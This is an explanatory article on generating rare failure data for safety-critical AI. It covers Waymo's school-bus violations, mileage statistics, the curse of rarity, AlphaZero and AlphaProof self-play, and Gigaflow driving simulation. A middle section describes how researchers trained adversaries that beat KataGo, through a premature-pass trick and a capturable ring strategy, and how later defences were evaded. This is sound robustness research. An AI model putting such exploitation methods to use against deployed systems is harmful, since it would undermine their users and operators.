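# Generating rare failure data for safety-critical systems without a perfect simulator

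## Why real operation supplies too few failures

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or do other grave harm, such as a driverless car, a surgical robot or the controls of a power grid. A failure here means any outcome that breaks a stated safety requirement, so driving past a school bus with its stop sign out is a failure even if nobody gets hurt. Engineers increasingly build such systems around a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to what it does. They need examples of failures to train the policy and more to check it, but a system good enough to put into service produces few of them.

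The usual remedy is to generate the missing examples in a simulator, a program that computes what would follow from the system's actions. This computation can be exact for a board game but is approximate for a street. The difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the matching real situation is called the sim-to-real gap. A simulator's fidelity is how accurately it reproduces a particular property of the real system or its surroundings, so the same simulator can have high fidelity for braking distances and low fidelity for pedestrian behaviour.

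### A failure that arrived with a software update

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that shows its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis began breaking this law. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved off again while its lights still flashed or its stop arm was still out.

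The software already included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and these had not caused the problem before. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions differently, and it sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction and drove it on. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and replaced the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

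These failures were rare even while the fault was present. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer said its vehicles had thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country. By late January 2026, Austin had counted at least two dozen violations. If "thousands" means 2,000, the fleet had about 36,000 encounters between mid-September and late January, and fewer than one in a thousand led to a violation. This estimate is crude because it divides one city's violations by the whole country's encounters, but it gives the order of magnitude. In December 2025, according to Waymo, the company and Austin's school officials discussed gathering data on the different ways a bus's lights can flash and look (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).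 This suggests that ordinary service had not supplied enough examples.

The car made its mistake after it had already reacted to the bus. It had to slow or stop, and then respond to a scene that its own waiting had helped to shape. Playing recorded video of school buses to the perception software, and checking that it recognised them, would probably have revealed nothing wrong. Catching the mistake would more likely have required a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it observes next.

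### Training and testing need different samples

Suppose Waymo stages 1,000 school-bus encounters on a closed track, with conditions such as glare, rain, a broken lamp, or a bus half hidden behind a lorry. These encounters are valuable for training, which needs many varied examples, and it does no great harm that broken lamps are far more common on the track than on Austin's roads.

Suppose the car fails in 50 of the 1,000 staged encounters. The testers can't conclude that it fails at 5% of real school buses, because they chose how often each difficulty came up. If they know how often each staged condition occurs in service, they can weight the results to estimate the real failure rate, as in importance sampling. Without those frequencies, the 50 failures can still help engineers fix the car, but they are of little use for estimating its risk.

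A random sample of 100,000 ordinary encounters gives a tester an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. But if one encounter in a thousand ends in failure, the sample will contain only about 100 failures, and many of those will be similar.

### How many miles a clean record takes

Take the simplest testing problem, a car that has not failed yet. Assume it has the same small probability F of failing in every mile, independently of the other miles. It then covers n miles without a failure with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the highest F still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5%:

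(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small F, ln(1 − F) is approximately −F, so F ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If no failures occur in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The best-known application is *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They took the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the standard for a driverless car to meet. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles, the distance the car would have to drive without a death to show that it meets the standard. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

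A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would nearly always fail this test, because it has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To have an even chance of passing, a car would need a true rate of about 0.25 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a quarter of the human rate. A single death during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which increases the required distance to roughly 435 million miles.

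Kalra and Paddock regarded the clean record as a lower limit, since real cars will have failures, and worked out two more demanding cases. One was to measure the failure rate to within 20%. The other was to show that a car 20% safer than human drivers really is safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Their results, with the years their 100-car fleet would take:

| Aim (at 95% confidence) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
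|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show that a 20% safer car is safer | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Waymo's fleet is far larger than 100 cars, and by the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That is almost exactly the RAND distance, but the record includes at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after being hit by an oncoming car, according to federal crash data cited in Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash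 less than humans*. Whether this counts as a Waymo failure depends on the safety requirement, which is a good reason to state the requirement before the test. If this is the only death that counts, the upper bound for 271.3 million miles is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human average. Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics.

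The human average also changes. It was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA estimates in Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* (2026), and 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At 1.02, the clean record would have to reach about 294 million miles. The comparison is approximate because the national rate covers every kind of road, while Waymo's own analysis covers city streets.

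Injury rates are much easier to measure, as expected from the table. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, found that over 50 million miles Waymo vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A gap that wide takes far less driving to detect than a gap of 20%. Real driving therefore provides less evidence about the rates of more severe outcomes.

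### Why a software change reopens the question

All of this arithmetic assumes a fixed failure rate, but a fleet's rate changes as its owner updates the software. Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by a succession of software versions, each in effect a different driver. By Clubic's figures, the fleet was covering about 50 million miles a quarter in the spring of 2026. At that pace, it would have driven about 27 million miles in the seven weeks between the wide release of the faulty school-bus software and the start of the repair. Even with no deaths, that mileage would only put an upper limit on the death rate of about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human figure.

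It would be silly to throw away all earlier evidence after every update, since most of the behaviour carries over, but it is hard to know which part does. The August release changed the prediction method, but the trouble came from a yielding feature that the release had apparently left alone. An engineer who retested only what had changed could easily have missed it. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) accept that software changes can require new evidence, and add that road testing exposes people to the failures the testers are looking for. Kalra and Paddock expected the burden to grow as the cars improve, with many millions of miles needed to verify a change statistically.

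The school-bus repair needed separate evidence that it worked. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes a failure in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The outward failure was the same as before, but this time it followed a wrong human answer. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said it did so because "a majority of incidents" came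 after the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

A failure this common can at least be measured in service. If the old software failed once per thousand buses, 3,000 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the new version fails less often. A national fleet might collect those in a week or two, but any failures during the test would endanger children boarding the buses.

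### The curse of rarity

The shortage of failures also affects training, but in a different way. A program trains a neural network by adjusting the network's parameters in many small steps. At each step, it draws a batch of n samples and computes a gradient for each, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most improve the objective. It then moves the parameters in the direction of the average gradient.

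Suppose that only a fraction p of samples are dangerous, and only those carry information about avoiding a crash. In the simplest case, every dangerous sample contributes the same gradient g and every other sample contributes zero. The average gradient over n samples then has an expected value of pg and a variance of p(1 − p)g²/n. The relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the expected value, is about 1/(np) when p is small. If dangerous samples become ten times rarer, keeping the same relative variance takes ten times as many samples. When p is one in a million, a batch of a million samples has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous samples.

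Liu and Feng (2024) named the problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* and proved a result for the case where ordinary samples also produce gradients, which cancel out on average but vary widely between samples. They compare two estimates from the same batch. The first averages the gradients of all samples, while the second sets the gradients of ordinary samples to zero so that only the dangerous samples contribute. Both have the correct expected value, but the variance of the first is at least 1/p times as large.

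To prove this, let Y be one component of a sample's gradient, with mean μ, and assume that Y² is as large on average in dangerous samples as in the rest. Per sample, the filtered estimate has variance p·E[Y²] − μ². Since p is below 1, this is at most p·(E[Y²] − μ²), which is p times the variance of the unfiltered estimate. The unfiltered variance is therefore at least 1/p times the filtered variance. Liu and Feng define rarity as r = −log₁₀ p, so 1/p equals 10ʳ, and they describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity.

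The theorem compares two ways of using the same data. Filtering removes the noise from uneventful miles, but the estimate still rests on about np useful samples and its relative variance still grows as 1/p, so developers still need to find or make more dangerous samples. Liu and Feng also say that the assumption about Y² is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. Once the network handles ordinary driving well, the gradients from that driving should shrink, leaving the shortage of dangerous samples.

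It is also not obvious which samples belong in the useful fraction. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in their longer preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, that crashes alone are not enough, because the policy also has to learn from near misses, which show how a crash can be avoided. Even within a recorded crash, the seconds before anything went wrong may contain nothing useful to learn. Each improvement in safety also makes p smaller, so the next improvement is harder to learn.

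Liu and Feng estimate that in perception, the part of the software that identifies objects from sensor readings, common cases often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one. The standard corrections, such as giving rare classes more weight, handle ratios below about a thousand to one. A wrong label in one camera frame rarely matters, but the same wrong label over many frames can hide a pedestrian until it is too late. These repeated errors are much rarer than single ones, which makes the imbalance worse. Engineers cannot calculate their frequency by multiplying single-frame error rates, because whatever caused the error in one frame is usually still there in the next.

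Small prediction errors matter most in the situations with the least data. Liu and Feng give the example of a jaywalker, where a slight error in the predicted path leads to either a needless emergency stop or a collision. A pedestrian model trained mostly on people who wait at the kerb can have a very low average error and still predict poorly for the few who run.

The noisy gradients directly impair planning, the choice of what the car does, when engineers train the planner by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The main alternative is to prove mathematically that a planner is safe under stated assumptions, for instance that the unknown part of the car's dynamics stays within bounds. Those assumptions also have to hold in rare events, and engineers have few observations of such events to check them against.

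### When a simulator can supply the missing failures

Programs have reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, whose number of states Liu and Feng put at about 10³⁶⁰, so complexity alone does not separate driving from the problems that simulation has solved. The programs learned through self-play, in games against copies or earlier versions of themselves, and this was possible because Go can be fully simulated. Its rules are known, so a program can compute the result of any move without error. The board and the record of play contain everything that affects what can happen next. Every finished game has an exact outcome label. The program can also return to any position and try another move as often as its computing resources allow.

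Driving lacks known rules mainly because no equation predicts what people will do, such as when a driver loses patience behind a school bus. The physics of a car is well understood, but Liu and David (2026) point out in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* that simulators often leave out friction, sensor delay, noise and changes of light. Simulated data also tends to lack rare events. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts that can each be simulated or real: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the car's own position, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its driving software. For example, a real car on an empty track can brake for virtual pedestrians, which makes the braking real but doesn't make the pedestrians any more realistic. Errors in any part can produce a false alarm, where the system fails in simulation but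 not in the matching real test, or false confidence, where it passes in simulation but fails in reality.

The complete state is also unavailable in real driving. A car's sensors miss whatever is behind a parked van, and no sensor can measure people's intentions. A simulator has the complete state of its own invented world, but engineers who rebuild a real scene in one must guess everything the sensors did not record.

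Some outcomes are harder to label than others. A collision is easy to label, and so is passing an extended stop arm, at least afterwards and on video. Near misses are harder because no clear threshold defines them. Even after a fatal crash, people can disagree about whose failure it was, as the death of the motorcyclist in 2025 shows.

Events on a real street cannot be reset and run again. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a company statement that, based on Waymo's model of human drivers, a fully attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. That estimate may well be right, but it can only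 come from a model because nobody can repeat the event with a human driver.

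## Self-play where the rules can be simulated exactly

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used an exact simulator to train AlphaZero entirely on games it played against itself. The program started from random play and within 24 hours surpassed strong earlier programs at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Self-play data can still leave out situations that the program handles badly. KataGo, a later Go program trained in much the same way, is stronger than top professionals in ordinary play, but it lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

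### The AlphaZero training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop built around one neural network. The network takes a position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the result for the player to move. On the scale used for v, −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

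Before each move, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search to improve on the network's initial probabilities, p. It runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The search favours moves with a high p, a good average value so far and few visits. The network evaluates the new position, and the program adds that value to the running average of every move that led there. The search therefore soon stops visiting moves that looked good at first but keep leading to bad positions. After 800 simulations, each move's share of the visits gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because it takes account of what happens next.

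The program picks a move in proportion to those visits, plays it, and searches again for the other side. When the game ends, the rules give the result z. Every position in the game now has two training targets, the search probabilities π and the result z, and the program adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts. If v was 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, so the next search starts from roughly the probabilities this one produced. The third term, weighted by a small constant c, keeps the parameters from growing too large. The updated network then plays the next games.

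For Go, 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) played 21 million games in 34 hours, while 64 newer chips trained the network. Chess took 44 million games and nine hours. DeepMind trained the version it published a year later for longer. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) put that version's Go training at roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours.

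### Why the data is cheap and correctly labelled

The 34-hour run used an average of about 29 seconds of one chip's time per game. At 250 moves a game, typical for a long game of Go, the run produced about 5 billion positions, and no human had to label any of them.

AlphaZero's labels came from what Silver and colleagues call "perfect knowledge of the game rules". It used the rules to compute the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it.

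The result z correctly records who won that game, but not necessarily who would have won with best play. If White has a winning position but blunders 40 moves later and loses, the training data marks the winning position as a loss. These errors tend to average out over many games and become rarer as play improves, but they do not average out when both players make the same mistake every time. In self-play the two sides share one network, so if neither side's search finds the move that captures a group of stones, the group survives and the label records it as safe.

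### Formal proof

Mathematics written in a formal language is a closed setting like Go. Lean is one such language, and its kernel, the trusted core of the software, checks every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applies the AlphaZero loop to Lean. A position is the list of statements still to prove, with the available assumptions, and a move is a tactic, a short command that transforms the list. A network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries the tactics, Lean computes the effect of each one, and the network learns from the proofs that Lean accepts.

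Unlike a game of Go, which always ends with a result, a search for a proof can run out of time without settling whether the statement is true. For each attempt, AlphaProof's training system randomly chooses whether to look for a proof or a disproof, and it discards attempts that find neither.

AlphaProof also lacks a single starting point like Go's empty board, from which every other position can be reached. Legal moves don't lead from a theorem about prime numbers to one about inequalities, so Hubert and colleagues had to supply the starting points. They used a language model to turn about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. This took about 100,000 TPU-days, compared with 80,000 for the main training. Experts checked the translations of 50 Olympiad problems and found only 60% correct. AlphaProof could still train on a mistranslated problem, because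 Lean checks a proof against the statement as written, but proving that statement would not settle the original problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Later provers have done much better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Some designs also generate their own problems. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyses a kind in which one model proposes theorems slightly harder than those a second model can already prove, which is closer to self-play in the strict sense. In all of these systems, Lean guarantees that the labels are correct, but the range of mathematics the systems learn depends on where the problems come from.

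### How often self-play meets a rare position

In Go, the positions a program sees in self-play depend on its policy. Let d be the probability that a game played by the current policy contains a given pattern. In N games, the expected number containing it is N × d. If the pattern appears in one in a billion games and the program plays 50 million, the expected number is 0.05, and the chance of seeing the pattern at all is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%.

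If a situation arises once in a billion games, the rule of three gives about 3 billion games for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. AlphaZero's 2017 run played about 170 games of Go per second, so this would take about 200 days. One example is unlikely to teach a network much, and collecting 1,000 would take a trillion games, or about 185 years at the same pace.

Probabilities this small arise easily. If a pattern appears only after nine particular moves, and the policy plays each of them one time in ten, the pattern occurs once in a billion games. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that it occasionally tries unlikely moves. This does little to produce a pattern that takes a long plan to build, because the search usually abandons moves that look bad and the noise at each move is independent of the noise at the last. As the players improve,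 they may also stop making the odd moves that led to the pattern, which lowers d further.

The curse of rarity applies here too, since even a huge error on a one-in-a-billion pattern barely changes the average error that training reduces.

Most unvisited positions cause no trouble. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions (Liu and Feng give 10³⁶⁰, which is closer to the usual estimate for the number of possible games), so 5 billion is a tiny fraction. A program trained on them can play well only if its network generalizes from the positions it has seen to similar ones. This evidently works across nearly all of ordinary Go. The positions where it fails are hard to find, and the program's results against itself are a poor guide to them.

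### Training an adversary against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, an open-source Go program. Its strongest network had by then received more than 15,000 GPU-days of training (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip). There was some reason to expect KataGo to withstand the attack, because self-play rewards any trick that beats the current policy and, under idealised conditions, provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

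Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program with a modified version of the AlphaZero loop. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. AlphaZero's search uses one network to predict both sides' moves, which makes sense when a program plays itself. The adversary's search instead took the opponent's moves from KataGo's network, so it looked for moves that work against KataGo in particular. This required the researchers to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, but not to see its parameters.

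An adversary with random parameters loses every game against a superhuman opponent, so it has no wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more deeply.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would agree to remove such stones before counting, but under the computer rules KataGo was set to use, the stones cost KataGo the points for that whole area. A game of Go ends when both players pass, so when KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while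 its moves could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

Repeating the attack on the patched version of KataGo produced a new adversary that found a weakness in the play itself. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a group that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

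This second adversary used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at 4,096 visits (roughly, the number of simulations the search runs before each move). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Deeper search therefore helps KataGo, but few users could spare that much computing time.

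The adversary is a poor Go player that human amateurs beat, but its method is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

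*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, notes that these ring positions rarely occur in human games but a player can create them reliably. They are probably rare in KataGo's self-play too, which would explain why so much training didn't remove the weakness.

### Defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. In a run of 50 million games, this would supply 40,000 examples, compared with the 0.05 expected for the pattern in the calculation above. The change worked well against the original attack, and a network released in May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained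 the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed up on this defence and tried two more. The first was a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained an adversary against the latest defender, then trained the defender with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The second was a Go program trained from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to assess. The table shows how each defence performed against adversaries trained to beat it, with the result of Wang and colleagues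 in the first row.

| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | ring, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
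| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much training on ring positions as the one from May. The extra training clearly had not fixed the weakness, though the rise from 47% to 65% does not mean that it did harm, since the adversary had also trained for longer. In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. KataGo's developers added examples of both attacks to its training in February 2024, but the May 2024 network still lost most of its games to an attack that used a larger ring.

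The arms race achieved more than the win rates suggest. Its final defender usually beat every adversary from earlier rounds, and the separately trained adversary, which won 81% of games at 512 visits, won only 4% at 4,096. But the ninth adversary, which used about a quarter as much computing as the defender, kept winning at very high search settings. Its rings differed from earlier ones in ways people find trivial. The defender seems to have learned many particular rings without learning that rings in general can be captured, which human beginners learn easily.

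Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness. They suspect self-play, because playing an opponent with the same strength and the same way of reasoning does little to make a program explore. The network's design may still matter somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut the ring adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%.

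### What a directed search adds

One modest way to direct self-play is to change where its games begin. Tsai and colleagues give each position a score, its regret, equal to the average squared difference between the program's forecasts from that position onwards and the final result. For a position at move t of a game that ends at move T,

R(sₜ) = (1/(T − t)) Σᵢ (V(sᵢ) − z)²,

where the sum runs over the rest of the game and V is the search's value for the chosen move. Most positions score close to zero. Tsai and colleagues keep a small store of the highest-scoring ones, start half of the training games from that store, and lower a position's score as the program learns to handle it.

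The test started with a program that already played 9×9 Go well, winning 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. After 40 more rounds of ordinary self-play, it won 70.2%, a change within the margin of error. With 40 rounds that used high-regret starting positions instead, it won 78.2%. Restarting from random earlier positions gave no improvement, so the gain came from choosing high-regret ones.

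This method depends on the program's own games to reveal its mistakes. If both sides overlook the same capture, the forecast and the result agree, and the position gets a low score. The candidate positions also come from the program's own games and searches, so a pattern it almost never reaches will almost never enter the store. Tsai and colleagues measured playing strength, and it is unclear whether their method would have found the rings.

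An adversary avoids both problems because it has its own network and a different goal. It benefits from steering the game towards positions that KataGo handles badly, even if KataGo would rarely reach them by itself. In the earlier calculation, this raises d from almost zero to nearly one. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their adversary did.

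An adversary's 97% win rate shows that the weakness exists and is easy to reach on purpose, but, as with the staged school-bus encounters, it doesn't measure how often the failure would occur in ordinary use, which here means how often KataGo would misjudge a ring in ordinary play. The adversary also tends to settle on the first trick that works. The ring attack appeared only after the researchers had blocked the passing trick, and all nine adversaries in the arms race used rings even though the gift attack shows that other weaknesses exist. A search may therefore find one failure repeatedly and miss others. Finding new attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much computing as the defence, and Tseng and colleagues recommend work on attack methods that need less computing and produce more variety.

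Go makes this kind of search unusually easy in one respect, because the simulator is the game itself. Whatever beats KataGo in training also beats it in a real match under the same rules. But those rules still have to be the ones people care about, since KataGo would have won the games it lost to the passing trick under ordinary human scoring. Similarly, an adversary in a driving simulator can "win" by exploiting an error in the simulated physics or an impossible move by another car, and the simulator will still label the result a crash.

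## Self-play in approximate driving simulators

Self-play can produce a capable driving policy in a simulator that gets the rules of traffic roughly right, though no simulator captures them exactly. The best-known example is Gigaflow, a simulator and training method from researchers at Apple. Like AlphaZero, its policy learns without human examples and only among copies of itself. Several studies from 2026 have examined how policies trained this way behave around drivers that aren't copies of themselves.

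### How Gigaflow trains a driver

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, which simulates objects instead of camera images. The policy receives numbers that describe its own motion, the nearby lanes and road edges, the traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users. It does not receive their destinations or accelerations. About three times per simulated second, it picks one of 12 actions, each a change in forward acceleration combined with a change in sideways acceleration. Leaving out images makes the simulation very fast, but it also means that most perception failures can't occur in it.

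Each simulated world in Gigaflow holds up to 150 agents that drive to random destinations on stretched, skewed or mirrored versions of eight town maps. One neural network controls all of them. Lorries, bicycles and pedestrians differ only in their size and in how quickly they speed up and turn, so pedestrians move like very small cars.

Copies of one network would normally all drive alike, so Gigaflow varies what each agent gets rewarded for. Agents gain reward for reaching destinations and lose it for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration or running red lights. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws random weights for most of these terms and gives them to the agent as an input, a technique known as reward conditioning. The penalty for a collision is α + 0.1v, where v is the agent's speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per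 second, the most careful agent therefore loses 4 points for a collision and the least careful loses 1. This teaches the network a range of driving styles. Since no agent can see another's weights, each has to be ready for a driver who runs red lights or, occasionally, drives against the traffic. In Gigaflow, up to 5% of agents are also sometimes blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

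Most of this driving is still uneventful. A second network predicts the reward that should follow from each situation, and an action's advantage is how much better or worse it turned out than predicted. Gigaflow discards every sample whose advantage has an absolute value below 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of samples and raises training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. In a shorter comparison run, the policy trained without the filter also levelled off at a clearly lower score on one of the driving tests. The filter only removes noise and cannot add dangerous samples, which have to come from the randomised drivers.

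Training in Gigaflow covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days, with eight GPUs running 38,400 worlds at once. That distance is more than three and a half times what Waymo's fleet had driven without a driver by June 2026. At under $5 per million km, the training cost less than $8,000.

### The benchmark results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three public benchmarks without further training. CARLA is an open-source simulator with routes of 1 to 3 km and staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. The other two, nuPlan and Waymo's simulator Waymax, start from recordings of real traffic and run for 8 to 14 seconds. All three scores have a maximum of 100, but their definitions differ.

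| Benchmark | Control of the other cars | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Scripted rules | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, 1,118 scenes | Intelligent Driver Model | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, 44,097 scenes | Intelligent Driver Model | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula for following the car in front. It sets a car's acceleration to

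a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where a is the car's acceleration limit, v its speed, v₀ the speed it wants, s the gap ahead and s* the gap it considers safe. On an empty road the car speeds up until v reaches v₀, and it brakes when s falls below s*. So although real human traffic supplies the starting positions in nuPlan and Waymax, a formula drives the other cars from then on. Gigaflow's policy had not trained against that formula, which makes these results fairly good evidence that it can handle unfamiliar traffic, if only of a predictable kind. The CARLA result is less of a surprise, because the training maps were altered CARLA maps.

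The researchers also watched every collision, 15 in nuPlan and 187 in Waymax. In nuPlan, nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as another road user appearing inside the car. In four, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax, the researchers blamed 104 collisions on IDM cars, some of which swerved straight into the policy's car, and 78 on scenes that began with two road users already overlapping. They judged the other five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

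The developers judged their own system here, although they published videos of the incidents. An outsider might well be stricter about the collisions involving red-light runners, since avoiding other people's mistakes is part of driving. But even a much stricter reading would attribute most of these collisions to the test, so the raw count of 187 greatly overstates the policy's failures.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

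Gigaflow's policy drives over 3 million km, or 17.5 years, between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road as an incident. For reference, the researchers give a human figure of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States. Gigaflow's measure is stricter in one way, because it includes minor bumps, most of which are never reported to police. But it does not include running a red light, and it would not include driving past a stopped school bus.

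The figure comes from a simulated world with 50 agents, all controlled by the same policy and set to drive cautiously, with the collision penalty at its maximum. The researchers removed the random errors in vehicle motion, replaced the erratic traffic lights used in training with CARLA's normal ones, and let the agents make 15 decisions a second instead of three. They also made the vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side, which left a little more room between them. The smallest agent was 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so none was as small as a pedestrian.

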